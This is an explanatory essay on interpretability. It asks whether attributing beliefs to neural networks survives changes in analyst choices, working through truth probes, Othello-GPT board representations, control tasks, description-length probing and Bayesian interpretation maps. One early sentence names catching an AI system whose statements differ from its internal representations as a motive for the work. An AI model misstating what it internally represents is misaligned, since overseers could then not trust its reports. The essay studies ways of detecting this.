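# Do belief attributions to neural networks survive a change in the analyst's choices?

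## What is attributed to a network, and what the analyst chooses

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the program does some task well, but reading them afterwards reveals almost nothing about how it does the task. Researchers therefore often explain a trained network in the words people use about one another. They write that the network knows the capital of France, represents the position of a piece on a board, or wants to win. A *belief attribution* is a claim that a network holds something to be true, to some degree, based on its internal states, its behaviour or both.

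A belief attribution always depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network. The researcher picks a question, some example sentences, a place inside the network to measure, and a rule for turning measurements into a verdict. Other choices would usually also have been reasonable, and often nobody has checked whether they would have given the same verdict. This matters because one hope is that these methods will catch an AI system whose statements differ from what it represents internally.

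*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models, networks that learn to predict how a text continues, on statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India." A model may complete this sentence correctly, but perhaps only because "Surat" and "India" often appear close together in text. It may answer "true" to one wording of the question and "neither" to another. It may have an internal state that marks the statement as true, even if its answers don't reflect it. A researcher who wants to say that the model believes Surat is in India has to decide which of these would count as belief, and needs ways to find out which of them are true of the model.

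### Asking, reading and editing

Current language models share a design, the transformer, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains for philosophers. The model cuts a text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there, and the running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*. The model uses the final value of this total at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark"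 a low one.

The numbers the model computes between its input and its output are its *activations*. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. So a claim about what the model holds to be true in general is about the weights, but nearly everything a researcher measures is an activation or an output.

The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask the model. Dies and colleagues follow each statement with three options (true, false, neither true nor false) and count as the model's answer whichever option it gives the highest probability.

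A *probe* bypasses the answer. The researcher runs many labelled statements through the model, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a small separate classifier that predicts the label from $h$. If the probe is linear, it computes a score

$$g(h) = h\,\theta^{\top} + \beta,$$

where $\theta$ holds one fitted coefficient for each entry of $h$ and $\beta$ is a constant. A positive score means "true". Geometrically, $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations, and if true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers speak of a *truth direction*. The probe never receives the sentence, only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about.

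A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. To rule this out, the researcher can *intervene* by changing the activations mid-run and observing the output. For example, after the word "People", a model will probably predict "are" with a higher probability than "is". If a researcher edits the supposed representation of plural to singular, and the preference flips to "is", then the model was using that representation. With beliefs, it is much harder than with grammar to say in advance which outputs should change.

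### Two views of belief

Philosophers first debated this question about people. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) describes how Donald Davidson asked in the 1970s how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. David Lewis replied with a version in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about the brain. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" continues Davidson's approach.

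On the behavioural view, a network's belief is a pattern in its behaviour. The model believes that Surat is in India if assuming that belief, together with suitable desires, predicts its behaviour well. No particular neuron or vector has to correspond to the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this view empirically in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. On the other view, a belief is a state inside the system that, roughly, registers whether something is so and feeds this into what the system does next.

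Herrmann and Levinstein take the second view, for mostly practical reasons. To learn whether a person thinks $P$ likelier than $Q$, one can offer a choice between a dollar if $P$ and a dollar if $Q$. A language model can't collect the dollar and gives no sign of caring about it. They also argue that its behaviour is limited to outputting probabilities for text. But researchers can read and edit every activation in a model, which they can't do with a brain, and then start again with the model's memory wiped. The point about limited behaviour is somewhat weaker now. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, infer implicit beliefs from the tools that models choose to call during a task. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that belief in general requires an internal representation, but they think looking for one is the more promising approach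 for this kind of system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

Finding the right information inside a system isn't enough for the internal view either. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a dictionary and animal tracks in snow both carry information about the world, yet neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They add the stricter condition that truth must be the standard of correctness for a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, while nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states function properly when they help predict the text, whether or not the text is true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such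 states may represent the world without being beliefs. Further training in which human raters reward truthful answers can change that, because it selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. Oddly, two models could then have much the same activations on the sentence about Surat, yet only one would believe it because of how it was trained, and no probe would detect the difference.

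Chalmers proposes avoiding part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. He later introduced the term "quasi-belief", which he defines exactly as the behavioural view defines belief, without offering it as a theory of belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition and notes that Chalmers readily calls it a stipulation. These terms settle the vocabulary, but the analyst still has to choose which of the model's answers count as the behaviour to be predicted.

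### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state belief-like once a researcher has found a probe that reads it. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Beliefs can help explain why a model performs well only if many of them are true. The test questions need settled answers, so a claim like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" can't be used.

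*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with each other. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, give a paraphrase the same value as the original, and work for compound sentences. If the readings are degrees of belief, they should roughly follow the laws of probability.

*Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. If the truth direction for geography is the opposite of the one for arithmetic, that counts as two methods.

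*Use* requires the model to draw on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence of use.

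A state can do well on one standard and badly on another. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, on data that contained no negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, depending on the layers and the training method, which is roughly chance for a two-way choice. It fell even for probes trained partly on other negated sentences. Whatever the probes had found therefore failed a basic test of coherence. A state could also be coherent but often inaccurate, for example if it tracked what is true in a consistent work of fiction.

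Uniformity differs from the other criteria because Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as pragmatic, meaning that it concerns what is useful to the people doing the measuring. Simple linear probes provide weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a better theory of where in a model to look could make the same model count as uniform. The verdict would then change because the researchers' tools had changed.

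Chalmers's own programme, *propositional interpretability*, is broader. It aims to explain a system through its attitudes to whole propositions. This takes more than detecting which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" are equally active in "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the attitude as well as the proposition, since a system might believe that a war has broken out or have this as its goal. The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. In a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. No current method comes close to this. Probes, for instance, need somebody to supply the propositions and their truth values beforehand.

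### What the researcher has to settle

The table gives eight kinds of *analyst choice*, meaning anything the researcher could defensibly have set otherwise while the network stayed the same.

| Choice | One setting for the Surat claim | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Property and labels | True or false | True, false or neither |
| Data | Affirmative sentences about cities | Negated sentences and other subjects too |
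| Layer and token | The layer that separates true from false best, at the final full stop | A neighbouring layer, at the word "India" |
| Probe family | The direction from the average false activation to the average true one | A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes |
| Assumed world model | The world as an atlas describes it | The world as most of the training text describes it |
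| Prompt | "Is the following statement correct?" with three options | An open sentence for the model to complete |
| Bearer of the belief | The trained weights | One conversation with the model |
| Success measure | Share of unseen statements that the probe classifies correctly | Change in the output after an intervention |

With only three defensible settings for each, these eight choices allow 6,561 different analyses of one sentence about Surat.

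The first row has drawn the sharpest criticism. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most truth probes have only two labels. They propose that a model treats a statement $\phi$ as true when its internal knowledge $K$ gives enough support, $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$, as false when the negation has enough support, $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$, and as neither when both fall short. A two-label probe has to label the third case "true" or "false". The thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are also settings that the analyst chooses.

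Labels also come from people. A researcher can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false by checking a map, but Bissau may not have appeared in the model's training data, in which case the model has no belief for the label to match. A probe fitted to such labels may capture, in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's words, "*our* labeling choices". Similarly, a rescaled probe score of 0.5 could mean that the model is undecided or that the probe separates the classes poorly, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

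They also note that researchers commonly measure at the last token of a sentence, assuming that the model carries any signal of truth to the end. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be true or false until the word "Latvia", yet common probes confidently classify earlier words such as "the" and "city".

The analyst's choices also depend on one another. For each model and subject, Dies and colleagues use the layer where earlier work found true statements easiest to separate linearly from the rest. This rule is sensible, but anyone who changes how statements are labeled may end up measuring at a different layer.

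It is easy to overlook which entity is supposed to hold the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. On that account, "the model" in "the model believes that Surat is in India" may refer to as many entities as there are open conversations.

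### Robustness, and how it differs from a steady network

Write $M$ for the network, $C$ for a stated set of defensible choices, and $A(c)$ for the claim about $M$ that an analysis under choice $c$ delivers: "believes" or "does not believe". Take one choice $c_0$ as the reference. The rate of change is

$$r(C) = \frac{\left|\{\,c \in C : A(c) \neq A(c_0)\,\}\right|}{|C|}.$$

The network is held fixed and only $c$ varies. An attribution is *robust* over $C$ if $r(C) = 0$, and nearly robust if $r(C)$ is small. Suppose a researcher tries four layers, two probe families and two ways of labelling, which makes sixteen analyses, and two of them disagree with the reference. Then $r$ is 2/16, or 12.5%. If the other fifteen analyses agree with each other and only the reference differs, $r$ is 15/16, so a high $r$ may mean that the reference is the unusual analysis. Where the claim is a number, such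 as a degree of belief, the researcher would naturally report the range of $A(c)$ over $C$. Running every combination in $C$ and publishing the full spread of results is called multiverse analysis.

Calling an attribution "robust" is meaningless unless $C$ is stated. A researcher can lower $r$ by trying only near-copies of the first analysis, and a critic can raise it by including settings that nobody would defend. People will disagree about which settings are defensible, but if $C$ is stated, they can see what they disagree about.

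A network can also change its own answer, and this is a different matter. Dies and colleagues happen to have run an experiment that separates the two, because they make the same change in two places. They start from statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some concern fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others concern places they made up ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). In one arm they relabel a group of these statements as true and retrain the probe. The network is untouched, and its activations on a given test sentence are the same numbers as before. In the other arm they put 100 of the statements in front of the question, so that the network processes a different text. For both arms they compute a retraction rate

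$$\rho = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B_1|}{|B_0|},$$

where $B_0$ is the set of true test statements that came out as "true" at the start and $B_1$ the set that still does after the change.

For the city statements, the retrained probes retracted less than 2%. The median model retracted 27% with fictional statements as context, and 51% or 53% with invented ones, depending on how the researchers had built the invented names. By the definition above, only the context arm measures the network's steadiness. The probe arm measures robustness to a labelling choice, although Dies and colleagues present both arms as tests of the model's stability.

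Neither number supports a strong conclusion. Real truths kept the label "true" in every condition, so each retrained probe still had plenty of sentences like the Surat one to learn from, and a low rate is roughly what one would expect. In the context arm, a move from "true" to either "neither" or "false" counts as a retraction. The model may have processed the question as one about an invented world, since its context contained a hundred sentences about nonexistent towns.

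Still, models' answers do change with context, including on topics far from geography. Geng and colleagues define a *belief shift* as a change in the probabilities of a model's answers or actions after text has accumulated in front of the question. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted, compared with 24.9% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Reading long political texts shifted 13.5% of GPT-5's stated beliefs and 27.2% of Grok 4's. Geng and colleagues measured only what the models said and did. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examines internal representations, measuring the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without context and the ratio of their lengths.

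The prompt is hard to place on either side of this divide. It is on the list of analyst choices, yet rewording a question changes the network's input and therefore its activations, just as adding context does. How to treat it depends on the claim being tested. Chalmers separates *dispositional* beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep and a network would store in its weights, from *occurrent* judgements, which are active at a given moment. If the claim is that the weights store Surat's location, two fair wordings of the question measure the same thing, and a disagreement between their results counts against robustness. If the claim is about what the model judges at the end of a particular conversation, that conversation is part of what the researcher is measuring, and replacing it tests a different claim. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar distinction, treating agreement across paraphrases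 as part of coherence but leaving open how a model's beliefs should develop over a conversation. Chalmers suggests that models whose verdict depends on how they are prompted have no stable belief on the matter, and likens this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people.

### Stable and wrong, dependent and right

A robust attribution can still be false. Suppose all sixteen analyses in the example above used only affirmative sentences. Many properties coincide with truth on such data; Herrmann and Levinstein mention being easy to verify online and being something most Westerners believe. Probes of both families, at all four layers, might have detected one of these properties instead of truth. Every analysis would then lead to the conclusion that the model believes Surat is in India, and $r$ would be zero, but the agreement would reflect a flaw in the data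 that all sixteen share. Only a $C$ that varies the data, and not just the layer, can expose such a flaw.

Conversely, an attribution can change with the analyst's choice of threshold and be correct each time. Suppose a model's internal support for the Surat statement is 0.8. With the threshold $\zeta$ at 0.75 it believes the statement, and with $\zeta$ at 0.9 it doesn't. A report of "believes, at a threshold of 0.75" is exact. If the report omits the threshold, a second team that used 0.9 will seem to have refuted a result it fully agrees with.

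## The board position inside Othello-GPT

In a board game, the rules fix the position after every move and a short program can compute it, so people can't disagree about what a model ought to hold true the way they can with statements about cities. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello to test whether a network that only predicts moves also represents the board.

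In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It has 60 tokens, one per playable square, and its input is the squares played so far. The input doesn't include colours, rules or a board, and the weights are random at first, so the network begins with no information that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version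 on games that never opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so the network can't be relying only on memorised games.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer of Othello-GPT. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

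For each of 1,000 positions, they then picked a square and adjusted the network's activations, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe classified that square differently. If the network uses this representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. They took its top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

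In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained weights but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer with these labels, compared with about 75% for linear probes with black/white labels.

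Some algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m = +1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours. Let $t = +1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Writing black as $c = +1$ and white as $c = -1$, we get

$$c = m \cdot t.$$

Suppose a linear score $am + bt + k$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases, $(m,t) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, require

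$$a + b + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + k > 0,$$

and adding these gives $k > 0$. The two white cases require

$$a - b + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + k < 0,$$

which gives $k < 0$. So no such score exists. A network could store the product as an extra number, and then a linear black/white probe would succeed, but the low accuracy suggests that Othello-GPT doesn't store it in a linearly readable form.

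The 75% accuracy is about what a probe would get by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc, since about half the squares are empty on average over a whole game.

Since $m = c \cdot t$ as well, if a network stored absolute colours, linear probes would fail with "mine/yours" labels and succeed with "black/white" labels. The contrast therefore tells us something about the network, but it also depends on the analyst's decision to pool positions from both players' turns. On black's turns $c = m$, and on white's turns $c = -m$, so two linear black/white probes, one for each player's turns, should both succeed.

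Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to intervene, by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per position. They also found that some attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves, which is further evidence that doesn't depend on a probe's labels. In hindsight, relative labels suit the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions".

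*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) ran all four combinations of labels and probe types on the published network:

| Labels | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The reference here is the linear mine/theirs probe, and the network counts as representing the board if a probe reaches 85% accuracy. One of the four analyses then disagrees with the reference, so the rate of change $r$ is 25%. With a threshold of 95%, two disagree and $r$ is 50%. Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe would have passed either threshold with black/white labels, but they found that accuracy depends on the layer and on the number of hidden units in the probe.

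The reanalysis also includes a baseline that gives each disc the colour of whoever placed it and ignores all later flips. The reported figures imply that this baseline gets about 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe got only 74.5% right, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

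The claim that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves survived the change of labels, unlike the claim that the representation is essentially non-linear, and two different ways of intervening support it. However, the board may not be the network's only route to a prediction. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the first where their probes read all 64 squares correctly. Interventions still worked in this half of the game, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits, some of which can find legal moves on a nearly full board without using the whole position.

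Other networks trained on Othello give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### How much of the answer the probe computes

A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), raises a worry about the first study: perhaps the non-linear probe computed the board and the network didn't. For one step, this is probably what happened. When $m$ and $t$ are both $\pm 1$,

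$$m \cdot t = |m + t| - 1,$$

and a hidden layer can compute an absolute value with two units. A probe with two hidden units per square can therefore turn "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" by itself. Working out which discs have flipped over forty moves is much harder. The worry applies to interventions too, since causal analyses that allow unrestricted non-linear maps can also do the network's work for it.

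The *random-weights baseline* runs the same analysis on an untrained network, where any success comes from the input, the architecture or the probe. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had an error rate of at least 25.4% on an untrained Othello-GPT and 1.7% on the trained one. So the probes could not reconstruct the board from whatever traces of the moves pass through random weights. For linear black/white probes, the error rate was 26.7% on the untrained network and 20.4% on the trained one, a much smaller gap that on its own would suggest training had achieved little.

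The baseline also depends on the analyst's choices. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34–37% for linear probes on a randomly initialised network, whereas Li and colleagues' figures correspond to 71–73%. Always answering "empty" would be right about half the time, so the lower figures probably reflect a difference in how the two teams trained or scored the probes. In both comparisons, the best probes are much more accurate on the trained network than on the random one, but the size of the gap does not depend on the network alone.

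Random weights are also a weak baseline. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, trained so that its activations at each move serve only the next prediction. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic model, but it also predicted moves less well, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from myopia itself.

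Another check is to keep the trained network and change the probe's task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, an earlier language model. For their *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

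| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate, but the large one could have scored nearly as well on arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo.

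Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A version with untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors had a selectivity of only 20.6, though its accuracy was 96.3%. Accuracy alone could therefore suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained version and on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

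*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks because the representation may already contain information about the random labels. If a network's activations reveal which word it is reading, they contain most of what a probe needs for the control task. A high control score then reflects both the network and the probe. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on control labels and so looked unselective, although its other tests suggested otherwise.

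A control task therefore rules out only the shortcut it was built to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this by using two control tasks. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the answer when the researchers patch them into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, which suggests they detect more than position.

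*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations are clearly related to the labels, Bob can predict most of the labels with a simple rule, so the message can be short.

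In the *online* version, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at items $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S = n$. She sends the first block without any prediction, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. After each block, both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to compress the next block. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{n_i+1:n_{i+1}} \mid h_{n_i+1:n_{i+1}}\right),$$

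where $h$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe after block $i$. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short message. The *variational* version charges directly for describing the probe's weights, so a complicated probe costs more bits.

Description length and accuracy can give opposite rankings. On ELMo's word vectors, before any processing of context, a probe scored 96.3% on the control labels and 93.7% on the real ones, but the control labels took 302 kilobits to send with the online code and the real labels took 173. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was always shorter for the real task. Description length also separates trained networks from random ones. In one comparison on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the randomised one, while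 the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

For Othello-GPT, black/white labels would probably need a longer message than mine/yours labels, because the probe would also have to learn the product $m \cdot t$. Description length would then reflect the extra computation the probe has to learn, which accuracy does not measure.

### Fine-tuning on new tasks

Every test so far checks whether a researcher can find the board in the network's activations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an *inductive-bias probe*, which does not read activations, to test whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new.

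They begin with a postulated world model, which is a set of states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state to each input. In Othello, $\phi(x)$ is the board after the moves $x$. They then give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further ("fine-tune" it) on 100 labelled examples. They repeat this with 100 random labellings and look at how each fine-tuned network $f_D$ labels new sequences of moves. If a network learns new tasks in terms of the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label, even though the label itself is arbitrary. Sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The two scores are

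$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(f_D(X) = f_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(f_D(X) = f_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big),$$

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 1 is perfect. Both are needed, because a network that gives every sequence the same label gets a perfect R-IB.

This test avoids the dispute over labels. Renaming the discs "mine" and "yours" doesn't change which boards are the same, so it doesn't change the scores. The analyst still has to choose the states, though.

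A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues also tested four other kinds of network, and concluded that these networks rely only weakly on the board when they learn new tasks, although they almost always predict legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group boards that allow the same next moves. Among pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. All five kinds of network showed such a gap. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, even the incorrect boards often allowed the correct legal moves. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that late in the game the legal moves can appear before the full board.

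The random-weights baseline weakens the main conclusion. A transformer fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, doing as well as the trained one on the first measure and better on the second. It had never learned Othello, so a high score can't show that a network has learned the board, and a low score is hard to interpret. Vafa and colleagues report the legal-move comparison only for trained networks, so it isn't clear whether training produced that gap either.

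They defend the scores by showing that they correlate with performance on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging whether black or white has more discs. But they report only the absolute value of each correlation. For edge discs, the task with the strongest correlation, the figures in their tables show that accuracy correlates at about −0.96 with R-IB/(1 − D-IB), the ratio they use to combine the scores. Networks with better scores did worse on this task, although one untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the correlation. Training on Othello clearly helped the transformer judge which colour has more discs, with 95.6% accuracy for the trained network and 75.4% for the untrained one.

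The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.363 with 10 examples per task and 0.853 with 500. The test sequences were at most ten moves long, so the scores provide little evidence about later positions.

These results also do not directly contradict the earlier ones. Vafa and colleagues trained their own transformer, with 12 layers instead of 8, so both the network and the analysis changed. Fine-tuning also changes the weights. A network could use the board to predict moves and still learn a new task in some easier way, especially from 100 examples.

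*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) similarly limits what the original finding shows. It accepts that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, and that this can be called "understanding" if the word means only that use within Othello. It objects to treating the term "world model" as a reason to credit the network with more, such as an ability to learn new distinctions as a child does.

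## A counting machine that fits many priors

The rules of Othello define the world, so the analysts of Othello-GPT only had to choose how to describe it. For most belief attributions, the analyst also has to assume what kind of world the system has beliefs about and what the system believed before any evidence arrived. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) found that a system's inner workings don't always determine these assumptions, because one system can fit several sets of them equally well.

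One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. A machine receives the results of coin tosses and keeps two counters, $h$ for heads and $t$ for tails. Each toss adds one to the matching counter, and the machine does nothing else. Suppose it has received three heads and one tail. An analyst who can see every part of the machine wants to say what probability it assigns to heads on the next toss.

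### Interpretation maps

Virgo and colleagues describe a machine by its possible states and inputs and a rule for changing state when an input arrives. An *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns each state $m$ a probability distribution over a hidden variable, a feature of the outside world that the machine doesn't receive directly. For the coin, the hidden variable is the chance of heads, $q$. The analyst also supplies a model $\phi$, which gives the probability of each input for each value of the hidden variable. Here $\phi(\text{heads} \mid q) = q$.

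The attributed beliefs have to change as Bayes' theorem requires: multiply the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the new evidence, then rescale so that the total is 1. Suppose the machine moves from state $m$ to state $m'$ when it receives the input $s$. The map is *consistent* if every such move satisfies

$$\psi(q \mid m') = \frac{\psi(q \mid m)\,\phi(s \mid q)}{P_m(s)},$$

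where $P_m(s)$ is the overall probability that the belief at $m$ gives to $s$. An analyst who interprets the state and then updates the belief must end up with the same belief as one who lets the machine run and then interprets the new state. If $P_m(s)$ is zero, any new belief is allowed, because Bayes' theorem doesn't cover evidence that the believer had ruled out.

This condition excludes many maps. For example, Virgo and colleagues show that if every input can take a machine from any state to any other, all its states must get the same belief. But the condition doesn't depend on the machine's real environment. If somebody connects the two counters to a road sensor, so that they count cars and lorries, the coin interpretation is still consistent, even though the beliefs it attributes are wrong.

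### One state, many beliefs

Beta distributions are a convenient way to represent beliefs about $q$. The density of $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ is proportional to $q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution gets narrower as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. Suppose the analyst reads the state $(h, t)$ as $\text{Beta}(a+h,\, b+t)$. Then $a$ and $b$ describe the machine's prior, the belief it had before the first toss. Under the prior with $a=b=1$, every value of $q$ is equally likely. With $a=b=10$ the coin is probably close to fair, and with $a=1$, $b=9$ it probably favours tails.

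To check consistency, suppose the next toss is heads. Writing $\alpha = a+h$ and $\beta = b+t$, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by $q$:

$$q \cdot q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1} = q^{(\alpha+1)-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}.$$

After rescaling, this is $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \beta)$. The machine has moved to $(h+1, t)$, which the analyst reads as the same distribution. The same argument works for tails, and it doesn't depend on the values of $a$ and $b$, so the map is consistent for every $a, b > 0$. Reading the state as $\text{Beta}(1+2h,\, 1+2t)$ fails for this model because each head would count twice.

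After three heads and one tail, the expected chance of heads is

$$\frac{a+3}{a+b+4}.$$

By choosing $a$ and $b$, an analyst can put this anywhere strictly between 0 and 1.

The hypotheses can vary as well as the prior. Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that stores only the difference $k = h - t$. They interpret it as working out which of two coins it is observing, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. If both start equally likely, each head triples the odds on the heads-heavy coin and each tail divides them by three, so the probability of that coin is $3^k/(3^k+1)$. (The formula printed in the paper contains an error, since its two probabilities add up to one half.) This interpretation also fits the machine with two counters, because $h$ and $t$ determine $k$. After three heads and one tail, $k$ is 2, the probability of the heads-heavy coin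 is 0.9, and the chance of heads on the next toss is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$.

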